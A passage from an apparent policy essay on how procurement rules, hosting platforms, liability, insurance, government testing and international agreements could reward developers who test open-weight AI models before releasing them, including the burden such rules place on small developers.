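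Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer. If they switched to a better-tested model, the old developer would lose influence and perhaps a future customer, but no sales. Switching can also be slow, which hurts a careful developer that releases later. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

Governments could strengthen demand for tested models through the rules for what they and their contractors buy. For example, an agency could accept a capable open-weight model only if its developer had published worst-case tests. Extra weeks of testing would then help the developer win business.

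Current American proposals mostly reward models for being American rather than for being released carefully. The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A rule based only on nationality would favour an untested American model over a thoroughly tested Chinese one.

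Where a model comes from can matter for security, but whether its developer took care is a separate question. In a July letter to DoorDash, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar called for "risk-based safeguards" and for measures tailored to sensitive uses (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). A condition based on test results would fit that approach better than a ban by country.

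Either kind of condition requires the buyer to know which model it is buying. The chairmen warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Suppliers would need to keep records of the earlier models each model was built from. Few people who build on models can trace this today.

### Hosts, courts and insurers

Hosting platforms can reduce the gain from an early release by refusing to list a highly capable model until its developer publishes tests of how well it resists tampering. Most of a model's users find it through a few well-known sites, so a delay there would hurt the developer more than a ban from an obscure site. Platforms already delete some dangerous models, but they don't generally require developers to test a model before uploading it.

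If only one platform imposed the requirement, it would lose developers to its competitors, just as a single careful developer loses customers. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, and developers can also post model files on their own websites. The requirement would work better if the big cloud companies adopted it too, because the largest models are expensive to run and many customers rent them from a cloud.

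Liability makes developers pay for more of the harm their models cause. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A student's model should therefore be exempt, but a court may have to decide whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away weights to sell its cloud service.

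Victims of deliberate misuse would find it harder to win compensation. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A bank seeking compensation from DeepSeek would have to show that the weights were defective and that the attack would have failed with another model. DeepSeek could reply that the attacker chose the target and someone else built the tool.

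Insurance could replace a developer's small chance of a large court judgment with a regular premium. If an insurer charged less for models that had passed a tampering test, the developer would save money as soon as its model passed. An insurer might also refuse to cover a release until an independent reviewer had checked it.

Insurers need past claims to set a price, though, and open-weight models have produced few. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so thousands of claims could arrive at once. Some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Developers also have little reason to buy cover if they don't expect to lose in court, so insurance depends on liability and can't replace it.

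### Costs for small developers

Complying with a rule often costs a small company as much as a large one. A $2 million audit would add 1% to the budget of a $200 million training run, but 40% to the budget of a $5 million run. If small developers gave up, the largest companies would face less competition, and the people who most need open models might lose them.

Unclear rules make this worse. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished American framework favours large companies because they have read it. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A startup that hasn't seen the rules can't prepare for them or judge whether its next model might one day fall under them.

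One proposal is to use capability thresholds, which would exempt small or weak models and require expensive tests only if a model could do something seriously dangerous. Computation is easier to measure than capability, but a model well below a computing limit can still warrant worst-case tests, as gpt-oss did. The rules could require the full study only for models that do well on a cheap screening test. Someone other than the developer should run that screening test, because developers would have a reason to make their models look weak on it.

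Free testing by a government institute would make careful release easier for small developers, because their main burden would be the wait. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Those companies could afford to test their own models, so the same service would do more for a startup or a university group that planned to publish weights.

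The institute would need enough staff to finish testing on time. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out, which was too late to affect the release. If developers had to wait for such results, a slow institute could hold up a small company for months. A deadline for the testers would prevent that, as long as a missed deadline didn't automatically count as a pass for the most capable models.

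### Foreign developers and box-ticking

National rules can't control what a company publishes in another country. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep similar models from malicious people elsewhere. "What's the alternative?" he asks in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall).

A country still controls its own market. The EU applies its law to foreign developers that offer models there, and any government can set conditions for its contractors and for cloud companies on its territory. Such rules can reduce the commercial gain from a careless release even when they can't stop people from downloading the model. They could affect Chinese developers too, because those developers want foreign customers. Such rules would have little effect on a developer that a foreign government paid to spread its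 models.

An agreement between the United States and China would address the problem more directly. Hall reports that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI safety in September 2026. A modest agreement might require the same number of weeks of testing in both countries, and only for models above a shared capability threshold. If the testing period had a public starting date, each side would quickly notice an early release, because it could see when the other's weights appeared. It would be harder to check whether anyone had done useful tests during those weeks.

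That difficulty exists within countries too. A developer can wait for the required period, fill in every form and learn nothing about its model. Auditors can also test the wrong thing. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model", including what an AI agent is allowed to do. With open weights, someone other than the developer usually builds that system, so auditors should test the model with the kinds of tools others are likely to give it.

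Rules are harder to satisfy with paperwork if they specify what the tests must find out. A regulator could require the developer to let outsiders tamper with the model, to publish the altered version's scores, and to state in advance which results would delay release. The Accord's signatories could take this last step without a new law, before their auditors begin work.
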